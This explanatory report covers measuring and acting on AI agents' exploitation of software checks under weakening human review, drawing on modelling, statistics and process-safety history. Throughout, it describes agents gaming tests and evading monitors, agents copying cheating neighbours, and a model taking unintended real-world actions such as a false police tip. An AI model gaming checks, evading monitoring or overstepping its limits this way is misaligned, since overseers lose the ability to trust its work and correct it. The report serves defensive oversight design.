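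With EleutherAI's central settings, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and eventually settles at about 25%, above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Either tripling monitoring effort or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep it below 10%. EleutherAI stresses that several important settings rest on weak evidence. It assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. If only a tenth does, uncooperative work ends up at about 1.5%.

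In both models, bad behaviour spreads when detection is poor, but the two represent human oversight differently. EleutherAI's model holds safety effort fixed, so people don't relax when they see little misbehaviour. Evasion and growing complexity weaken monitoring instead. This may be why observed misbehaviour is a fairly useful signal in its results but a misleading one in the two-equation model. In EleutherAI's simulations, 35% of the sampled futures ended well. The share was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI work came to equal human work, and 29% where it was higher.

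Even when effort was constant, a low observed rate was never proof of safety. For every good path that EleutherAI sampled, there was a bad path whose observed misbehaviour rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate.

EleutherAI's main proposal for reducing the uncertainty is to keep old models and audit them again with newer tools. It found signs in Anthropic's published model reports that newer audits reveal more misbehaviour in the same model. A software company could do something similar with finished work by storing a random sample of items from each quarter, mixing old and new items, and having the same auditors examine them all without knowing the dates. If the auditors caught 20% of exploits in both groups, the estimated level would be uncertain, but the comparison between quarters would be fair. The example company could then learn whether its exploit rate had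 doubled without relying on two separate catch rates.

### Detecting a slow change

Before looking for a cause, a developer needs to know that something has changed. Comparing each month with the one before works badly for detecting gradual decline, because each monthly change is smaller than the noise. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls until the total is large enough to detect.

For example, a team might plant 100 reviewed seeds a month and have reviewers who normally catch 60% of them. Chance alone moves the monthly catch rate by about 4.9 percentage points (one standard error). Each month, the team measures how many standard errors the rate fell below 60%, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it goes negative. The chart signals a change when the total passes a set threshold, which is four in this example.

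| Month | Catch rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 56% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 53% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 54% | 3.9 |
| 8 | 53% | 4.9 |

No single month is as much as two standard errors below normal, but by the eighth month the chart has passed four. That is a typical delay for a lasting drop of one standard error. With no real change, a chart with these settings would give a false signal about once in 28 years. A rule that reacted to any single month two standard errors below normal would respond a little sooner, in about six months on average, but would give a false signal about once every four years.

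The developer should keep separate charts for the catch rate, coverage, active review time and the corrected exploit rate. In a combined score, an improvement in one measure could hide a decline in another. Krasnovsky also warns that software changes can make a fixed baseline out of date before the rare failure that the monitoring is meant to predict. When the developer swaps models, it should therefore restart the exploit chart that day and set a new baseline from the new model's first weeks. The catch rate on core seeds can continue on its old chart, because the seeds and reviewers have not changed.

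EleutherAI puts major model releases at about one every six months, but the chart above needs about eight months to detect a drop of one standard error. A developer that restarted everything at each release could miss a slow decline indefinitely, so long as each new baseline was only slightly worse than the last. Plotting the successive baselines would show the decline.

### Why correlation proves little

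If the charts show checking going down and exploits going up, the two can be strongly correlated by chance, because monthly figures are seldom independent. A backlog in March, for example, is usually still there in April. With twelve independent monthly points, a correlation has to be at least about 0.58, in either direction, to pass the usual 5% test. If each series has a correlation of 0.7 with its own previous month, twelve months contain roughly as much information as four independent points, and the threshold rises to about 0.95.

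Trends make it harder to rule out chance, because any two series that move steadily over a year will be strongly correlated, whether or not they are related. If a straight line accounts for 80% of the variation in each, their correlation will be about 0.8. The exploit rate would correlate just as well with the company's headcount or electricity bill if those also moved steadily. Comparing month-to-month changes instead of levels removes the trend, but it also removes most of any slow drift.

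Another problem with the corrected exploit rate is that its formula includes the catch rate. If auditors happen to catch few seeds one month, the catch rate comes out too low and the corrected rate too high. With samples as small as the example company's in its fourth quarter, this would produce a correlation of about −0.8 between the two series even if neither true rate changed. The developer can avoid this by randomly splitting its seeds in half, using one half to correct the exploit count and the other to calculate the catch rate it plots.

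The order of events is a slightly better clue. If trust is justified, exploits should fall before checking does, whereas under the feedback explanation, checking should weaken before exploits rise. But a third factor can affect checking and exploits at different speeds. For example, a surge of work might overload reviewers within days and only later fill the queue with badly tested tasks, which would look just like weaker checking causing exploits.

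### Varying audit depth at random

A developer can test the link directly by choosing at random which teams get deeper reviews. In half the teams, reviewers might read only the changed lines and tests, as usual, while reviewers in the other half also read the logs and do a fresh run. After three months, separate auditors who don't know which teams had the deeper reviews examine a random sample of work from every team, all at the same depth.

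Because a coin toss decides which teams get deeper reviews, busy teams, difficult projects and new models should be spread about evenly between the two groups. If the teams with ordinary reviews produce more exploits, the difference must come from the depth of review or from chance, and the developer can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large. If the developer relied on a correlation between review depth and exploits instead, it would have to identify and measure every other possible cause.

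The auditors have to sample work as the agents submit it, before anyone reviews it. Deeper review removes more exploits from finished work even if it doesn't change how the agents behave, so a comparison of finished work would show a benefit even without feedback. If the feedback explanation is right, agents in the deeply reviewed teams will also submit fewer exploits.

Randomising whole teams matters for the same reason. Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a developer varied review depth between changes in a single repository, exploits that lighter reviews missed could influence the agents whose work was reviewed more deeply. The two groups would become more alike, and the experiment would understate the effect.

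Such an experiment requires auditing a lot of work. If deeper reviews cut the submitted exploit rate from 3% to 2%, the developer would need about 3,800 audits in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if auditors missed nothing. Differences between teams could easily triple that number, and the developer would then need about 29 teams in each group at 400 audits per team. Planting opportunities to exploit the checks would reduce the number of audits needed because exploits are more common there. Detecting a fall from 12% to 8% takes about 880 planted opportunities per group, before allowing for differences between teams.

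The developer can run the test without weakening protection on risky work. In the highest risk tier, it can compare normal reviews with deeper ones and never go below normal. If it plans to introduce deeper reviews everywhere, it can randomly choose which teams get them first and compare those teams with the ones still waiting.

The experiment can miss feedback through training, because every team usually uses the same model. If the developer trains on approved work from the whole company, exploits that reviewers miss on lightly reviewed teams will affect the next model for everyone. To test for this feedback, the developer would have to train two small models, one on work that passed ordinary review and one on work that passed deep review, and compare how often each exploits the same planted opportunities.

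A similar experiment can test whether reported exploit counts affect how carefully reviewers check. The developer could show some teams the detected exploit frequency and others the corrected rate, both accurately labeled, and then compare the teams' catch rates on the same seeds. If the teams that saw the lower number caught fewer seeds, the developer would have direct evidence that its reports were making reviewers less careful.

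## Setting alarm levels and deciding what follows

A developer that tracks exploit rates and human oversight must also decide how bad each figure can get before someone has to act, and what that person must do. Deciding in advance is safer, because people under pressure to release a product will find reasons to delay acting. Oil and chemical companies have faced the same decision since a 2005 explosion that they had no reason to expect from their usual safety figures.

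### What BP measured at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. At one point the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and the liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

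The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in its 2007 report that a very low injury rate had misled BP. Most workplace injuries come from falls and other everyday accidents, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion. BP executives had considered intervening at the Texas City refinery but held off because injury rates had improved. The sociologist Hopkins adds in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that the refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average. BP paid the whole workforce a bonus in 2004 because the rate had fallen, although three people died at the site that year.

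BP also had a more relevant figure, its count of spills and other losses of containment, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. But according to Hopkins, this was not a measure that mattered to the company. Other records were incomplete. Of eight earlier releases from the same vent system, three were missing from every company database, and staff investigated only two as safety incidents. According to the site's own business plan, staff left some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences.

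### Leading and lagging indicators in pairs

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends both a leading and a lagging indicator for every critical safeguard. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) calls this "dual assurance". For plant maintenance, the leading indicator might be the share of critical equipment that staff inspect on schedule, and the lagging one the number of breakdowns caused by wear. Managers set a tolerance for each leading indicator, the point at which a deviation goes to senior management. HSE advises against letting the person responsible for the activity set the tolerance.

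HSE also says that if the leading indicators look bad but the lagging one looks fine, the company is probably measuring something too far from the safeguard that matters, such as general induction training instead of competence at a particular task. If the leading indicators look good but failures continue, the safeguard probably doesn't work.

This advice could be dangerous if applied to a raw exploit count, because a team that reviews code less carefully will find fewer exploits. A refinery, by contrast, will still notice a large leak even if it inspects fewer pipes. The developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a falling catch rate as the wrong measure just because the exploit count is low. It should compare the catch rate with the corrected exploit rate and with exploits that surface later.

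The American standard came out of the Texas City investigation. The CSB asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, to develop it. API's *Recommended Practice 754* divides indicators into four tiers, which Azizi (2016), in *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, describes as major incidents, less severe incidents, challenges to safety systems, and lapses in operating discipline. Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use within each plant. In testimony for API, Keim gave emergency drills, safety training on schedule, and the completion and results of equipment checks as examples of Tier 4 indicators. Companies that follow the standard have to use Tier 4 indicators.

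A software developer could use similar tiers. Tier 1 would cover escaped exploits that caused serious harm, and Tier 2 would cover those that caused less. Tier 3 would cover exploits that only the last check stopped, and Tier 4 would cover missed seeds and overdue audits.

The standard's history also suggests who should help write an AI version. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the agency had wanted a drafting committee that included regulators, environmental groups and scientists. API invited a broad range of people, but none from those groups took part. The CSB accepted the standard as an alternative to what it had asked for.

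### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

Azizi writes that a good set of indicators will serve as a "crystal ball". IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that leading metrics do not predict the future, but advises companies to track them because they give people a chance to act. *Process safety indicators a review of literature* found no "silver bullet" among the indicators in use, and reports doubts in the primary research about both the distinction between leading and lagging indicators and attempts to quantify safety.

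Hopkins thinks the distinction between leading and lagging indicators hardly matters. HSE's guide covers how much checking staff do, how often equipment fails a test, and how often it fails in use. The guide's formal definition makes failed tests a leading indicator, but its contrast between inputs and outcomes makes them a lagging one. Hopkins thinks a company should instead count failures in use if they are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate, and otherwise move back towards earlier events only as far as it needs to. He would not accept that safety had improved if coal mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died.

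His paper prompted a special issue of replies from academics and practitioners, and the disagreement continued afterwards. Direct evidence on whether these indicators predict accidents is still limited, so a developer can't assume that a limit borrowed from a refinery will give early warning of AI failures.

In software, coverage measures activity, missed seeds are failed tests, and escaped exploits are failures in use. By Hopkins's reasoning, escaped exploits should be the main measure. But a refinery can count most of its leaks, while a developer has to estimate its escaped exploits using the catch rate, so failed tests matter more in software than in his scheme.

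### Tying the limit on risk to the limit on checking

Carlucci and colleagues write that no established standard exists for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, and that attempts to outline one are still preliminary.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes alarm levels based on a warning method from the intelligence services. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any sign of loss of control. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The levels depend on observation, so weaker monitoring could keep the warning level low. A threshold for observed incidents therefore also needs a minimum standard for monitoring.

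Simple arithmetic links the two. Suppose managers will accept escaped exploits in at most a share T of all work items. The share that escapes is the true exploit rate multiplied by the chance that checking misses an exploit, so

required detection probability = 1 − T ÷ corrected exploit rate

If T is 1%, a corrected exploit rate of 2% requires a detection probability of 50%, and a rate of 4% requires 75%. A model that cheats twice as often therefore needs much better checking.

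Detection probability can't exceed coverage. A team that reviews 40% of its items will let at least 60% of exploits through, however good its reviewers are. If the limit T is 1%, that team will exceed it once the corrected rate passes about 1.7%. It then has to review more of the work, accept less of it, or use a model that exploits less.

### A decision table

Suppose a team usually has a catch rate of 60% and a corrected exploit rate of 2%. Its managers set three limits: a catch rate of at least 45%, a corrected rate of at most 3%, and at most 50 escaped exploits a month. The last limit is a count rather than a percentage, so that growth in the volume of work can also set off an alarm.

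| Catch rate | Corrected exploit rate | Escaped exploits | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Continue, and keep planting seeds at the same rate. |
| Too low | Within limit | Within limit | Restore audit depth and reviewers' time. Allow no new exemptions from review. |
| Within limit | Too high | Within limit | Repair the tests that agents are exploiting. If the rise began with an upgrade, retrain the model or return to the old one. |
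| Within limit | Within limit | Too high | Slow the intake of agent work until coverage recovers. |
| Too low | Too high | Within limit | Restore audits and withdraw automatic approval before the volume grows. |
| Too low | Within limit | Too high | Restore audits, slow intake and recheck recent approvals. |
| Within limit | Too high | Too high | Slow intake, retrain or roll back the model, and recheck recent approvals. |
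| Too low | Too high | Too high | Withdraw automatic approval, restore audits and roll back the model. Recheck the work approved since the catch rate began to fall. |

A team that doesn't measure might not notice when it crosses a limit. If it plants too few seeds to estimate the catch rate, it should treat the rate as too low. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar rule for their audits, in which work is put on hold if the audit meeting doesn't happen in time.

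Some warning signs are too unusual to track as a rate. Hopkins gives the example of an Australian gas plant where equipment became abnormally cold for a time before the plant exploded. Staff should have treated the cold as a warning. Likewise, a single exploit that disables a monitor or reaches outside the agent's environment should trigger an investigation, even if all three figures are within their limits.

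Each response also needs a named person and a deadline. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI developers' published safety frameworks and related documents and found a named authority who could expand a model's deployment, but none who could reduce it. The documents mention a power to pause or restrict models without identifying who holds it. The companies may have assigned someone internally, but if they haven't, an alarm could go off without anyone having clear authority to act on it. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a company correctly sees that it must stop an AI system, but its decision procedure takes so long that the harm happens first.

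### Six invented months

The table below applies these limits to a team that plants 40 seeds a month. The number of reviews stays at 2,000 a month while the volume of agent work doubles. Reviewers choose items at random, and everything they don't review is approved automatically.

| Month | Work items | Exploits found | Catch rate | Corrected rate | Escaped exploits | Limits crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
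| January | 2,500 | 24 | 60% | 2.0% | 26 | None |
| February | 3,000 | 22 | 55% | 2.0% | 38 | None |
| March | 4,000 | 20 | 50% | 2.0% | 60 | Escaped exploits |
| April | 5,000 | 20 | 40% | 2.5% | 105 | Escaped exploits, catch rate |
| May | 5,000 | 22 | 35% | 3.1% | 135 | All three |
| June | 5,000 | 21 | 30% | 3.5% | 154 | All three |

A manager who saw only the exploits that were found would think little had changed. Under the decision table, the team would have had to slow intake in March, also restore audits in April, and withdraw automatic approval and roll back the model in May.

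The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. March's estimate of 60 escaped exploits has a 95% range of about 27 to 117, so the true number may have been within the limit. June's range of about 71 to 310 is entirely above it. The evidence that the model got worse is weaker. The pooled corrected rates for the two quarters are 2% and 3%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in thirteen. Before rolling back the model, the team should therefore rerun a fixed test set on the old and new versions, which takes much less time than a rollback.

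The responses would also have very different effects. The next table shows how many exploits would have escaped in June under each, assuming nothing else changed.

| Response | Work items handled | Escaped exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 154 |
| Raise the catch rate to 60% | 5,000 | 133 |
| Return to a model with a 2% exploit rate | 5,000 | 88 |
| Halve the intake | 2,500 | 67 |
| Withdraw automatic approval | 2,000 | 49 |
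| Halve the intake and raise the catch rate to 60% | 2,500 | 46 |

Better reviewing alone barely helps, because people never see three fifths of the work. Ending automatic approval brings the number just under the limit, because nothing is used without a review, but it would leave 3,000 items a month waiting in the queue. Reviewers under pressure to clear them might become less careful, so the team should also give its agents less work.

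None of these steps removes the 518 exploits that escaped over the six months. If the team had acted in March and let no more through, it would have had only 124 to look for.

### The cost of false alarms

Chance will sometimes push a figure past its limit even if nothing has changed. A team with a true catch rate of 60% will catch fewer than 18 of 40 seeds in about 2% of months, which gives it a 20% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The limit on the corrected rate is less reliable because that figure depends on two samples. It would give a false alarm in roughly 5% of months, and the chance of at least one in a year would be

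1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If a team tracked three independent measures that each had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance would be 84%.

Frequent false alarms use up reviewers' time and add to the alert fatigue behind correlated control drift. Managers might then relax the limits until the alarms stop, which would also silence the real ones.

Waiting for two bad months in a row nearly eliminates false alarms on the catch rate but takes longer to detect a real drop. If the true rate falls to 40%, a single-month rule triggers an alarm after about a month and a half on average, and the two-month rule after about three and a half months. In the invented series, the two-month rule would have triggered the catch-rate alarm in May instead of April, after another 135 exploits had escaped.

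A compromise is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. After a single bad month, the team can plant more seeds, have fresh experts recheck the findings and stop granting exemptions. It should require a second bad month or a separate test before it retrains a model or returns to an old one. Fixed limits work best for detecting sudden drops, while the cumulative-sum charts described earlier are better for gradual ones.

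Returning work to normal should take more evidence than slowing it down. If one good month were enough, a team whose true catch rate was close to the limit would keep switching automatic approval on and off. It would be reasonable to require three good months in a row, with the same core seeds.

### Who holds the seeds and the figures

Hopkins warns that once a figure has consequences, people have a reason to manage the figure instead of the danger. Measures of activity are especially vulnerable because people can improve them in good conscience. For example, a manager can train more people by shortening a safety course. Hopkins argues that understating a count of equipment failures, by contrast, takes some dishonesty.

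Exploit counts lack this protection because they also fall when reviewers spend less time searching. The catch rate is harder to improve by accident, but people can still improve it without making the product safer.

| Who | How a figure could improve without any gain in safety | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Object to anything slightly odd, which raises the catch rate | Report false alarms next to the catch rate |
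| Reviewers | Open the logs without reading them, which raises recorded audit depth | Compare catch rates at each recorded depth |
| Managers | Ask for easier seeds, or pause seeding in busy weeks | Keep the core seeds unchanged and choose the dates at random |
| Managers | Relax a limit just after the team crosses it | Apply new limits only from the next quarter, and publish the old ones too |
| Model engineers | Train the model on the test scenarios or on the monitor's flags | Keep both away from anyone who chooses training data |
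| Company leaders | Adopt a narrower definition of an exploit | Recount a sample of old cases under the new definition |

The coordinator who holds the seed list should therefore report to someone who is not responsible for delivery dates or model training. Separate auditors should score the results without knowing which figures are close to their limits. HSE suggests that one person collect all the figures and raise the alarm, which makes it clear whose job it is. Someone else should still be able to recalculate the figures from the raw records in case that person comes under pressure.

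Paper records can hide the same problem. The CSB found a "check the box" habit at Texas City, where staff marked critical start-up steps as complete when nobody had done them. A developer could guard against this by having auditors repeat a few reviews recorded as deep.

Bodkin and colleagues note that outside auditors who rely on an AI company for income or continued access have a reason to overlook problems. The strongest safeguard they describe is a law requiring external audits by an auditor the company doesn't choose.

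Linking pay to safety also needs care. At Texas City, half of most workers' bonus depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, which was measured by injuries. Hopkins supports linking senior managers' pay to process safety if the targets cover things they control. A head of engineering could, for example, have a target for keeping enough experienced reviewers on high-risk work. Rewarding that person for a low exploit count would give them a reason to want less searching for exploits.

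### Other proposals for acting on weak oversight

The decision table covers the whole flow of work, while the comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues each cover a single piece of it. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible at short notice for up to about 90 minutes. These people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the contribution's design, how the software behaves and how they developed it, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

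In the late-fee example, an auditor might ask how the function calculates the fee for an invoice that isn't in the test file. Someone who approved the change after reading the agent's note would struggle to answer.

The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release any system that depends on the work, even internally, until the people responsible show that they understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. People can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place in the meantime.

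Bodkin and colleagues calculate that auditing 17 randomly chosen contributions each quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of all contributions would fail. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Samples of this size are enough to start an investigation but too small to follow a trend, since four failures in 17 audits would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. Staff might also cram before a meeting, so the notice is short and auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it.

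Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research AI does for them and how often people intervene. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has proposed a level of those figures at which it would restrict its work, and this gap is part of the case for the proposal. Anthropic's safety policy does have a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the company said in November 2026 that it had met it. This only partly answers the criticism, because the threshold concerns the speed of progress, not how well people understand or check the work.

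Bodkin and colleagues also discuss two ideas from Chan and colleagues (2026). In an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a company works out how much human and automated review each known defect had received. It also tracks the defect rate and the time to discovery for each level of severity. This could show, for example, that most of the serious defects had passed through silent approvals. However, it covers only defects that were eventually found, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are lagging. In oversight red-teaming, a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's own research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, to test whether its normal oversight detects this. This resembles planting seeds, with sabotage in place of exploits. Neither idea includes a limit at which work must stop, so a company would also need something like the decision table.

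Carlucci and colleagues want outsiders to see whether controls are weakening. They propose that developers publish summary figures in their safety reports and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The data would include the time from alert to intervention, the number of pull requests from agents relative to the number reviewers can handle, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

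This differs from the API standard, under which the detailed indicators are for the plant's own use. The confidential part matters because some details would help an attacker. For instance, a list of catch rates by type of exploit would show which exploits are most likely to get through. A developer could publish its overall catch rate, its limits and the dates it crossed them, and give the breakdown only to the auditor. Disclosure alone doesn't slow or stop any work, but it would make it harder for a company to quietly relax its limits.

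### Testing for lead time

A falling catch rate is a leading indicator only if it falls before failures occur. A developer can test this with its own incidents by fixing the alarm limits, listing the escaped exploits that come to light over the next two years, and calculating the share that entered use in the three months after an alarm. It then compares that share with the share of all months that fell within three months after an alarm, because if alarms are frequent, most exploits will follow one by chance.

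Suppose 12 separate incidents occurred over 24 months, and eight of those months followed an alarm. If the alarms were useless, about four of the incidents should fall in those eight months, and eight or more would fall there by chance only about 2% of the time. Several incidents caused by one bad week should count as one.

The test should measure warning time from the date each exploit entered use, not the date somebody found it. Suppose an exploit enters use on 1 March, the alarm sounds on 1 April, and a customer complains on 1 June. Measured from the complaint, the alarm came two months early, but it actually came a month after the exploit entered use. Weak checking makes this error worse because it delays discovery, so an indicator could appear to give longer warning only because people were taking longer to find exploits.

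Serious failures will probably be too rare for such a test at a single company. Developers could pool their results, just as a fatality rate can be meaningful for an industry but not for one site. They could also test whether alarms precede smaller escaped exploits, though a positive result would not prove that alarms also precede serious failures. Reverted changes would be a poor substitute, because the revert rate stayed flat at the company He and colleagues studied even as human review declined.

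The delay before discovery is a useful lagging measure. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sending a false tip to a Philadelphia police site in July. The police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. That delay shows the checks did not catch the action promptly, but it can't show whether oversight had been weakening beforehand. To test that, Anthropic would need figures on how well its checks were working in the months before July. It would also need to separate the time taken to find the tip from the time taken to report it.

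The average delay in finding exploits can mislead because people have had little time to find recent ones. An exploit that entered use last month and has already been found must have a delay of a month or less, and those that take longer to find are not yet in the average. A developer can avoid this by reporting the share of each month's estimated escaped exploits that people found within 90 days, once the 90 days have passed. In the invented series, 26 exploits escaped in January. If people found 13 of them by the end of April, the share would be 50%. If they found only 31 of June's 154 escaped exploits within 90 days, the share would fall to 20%, even though the number found had more than doubled.
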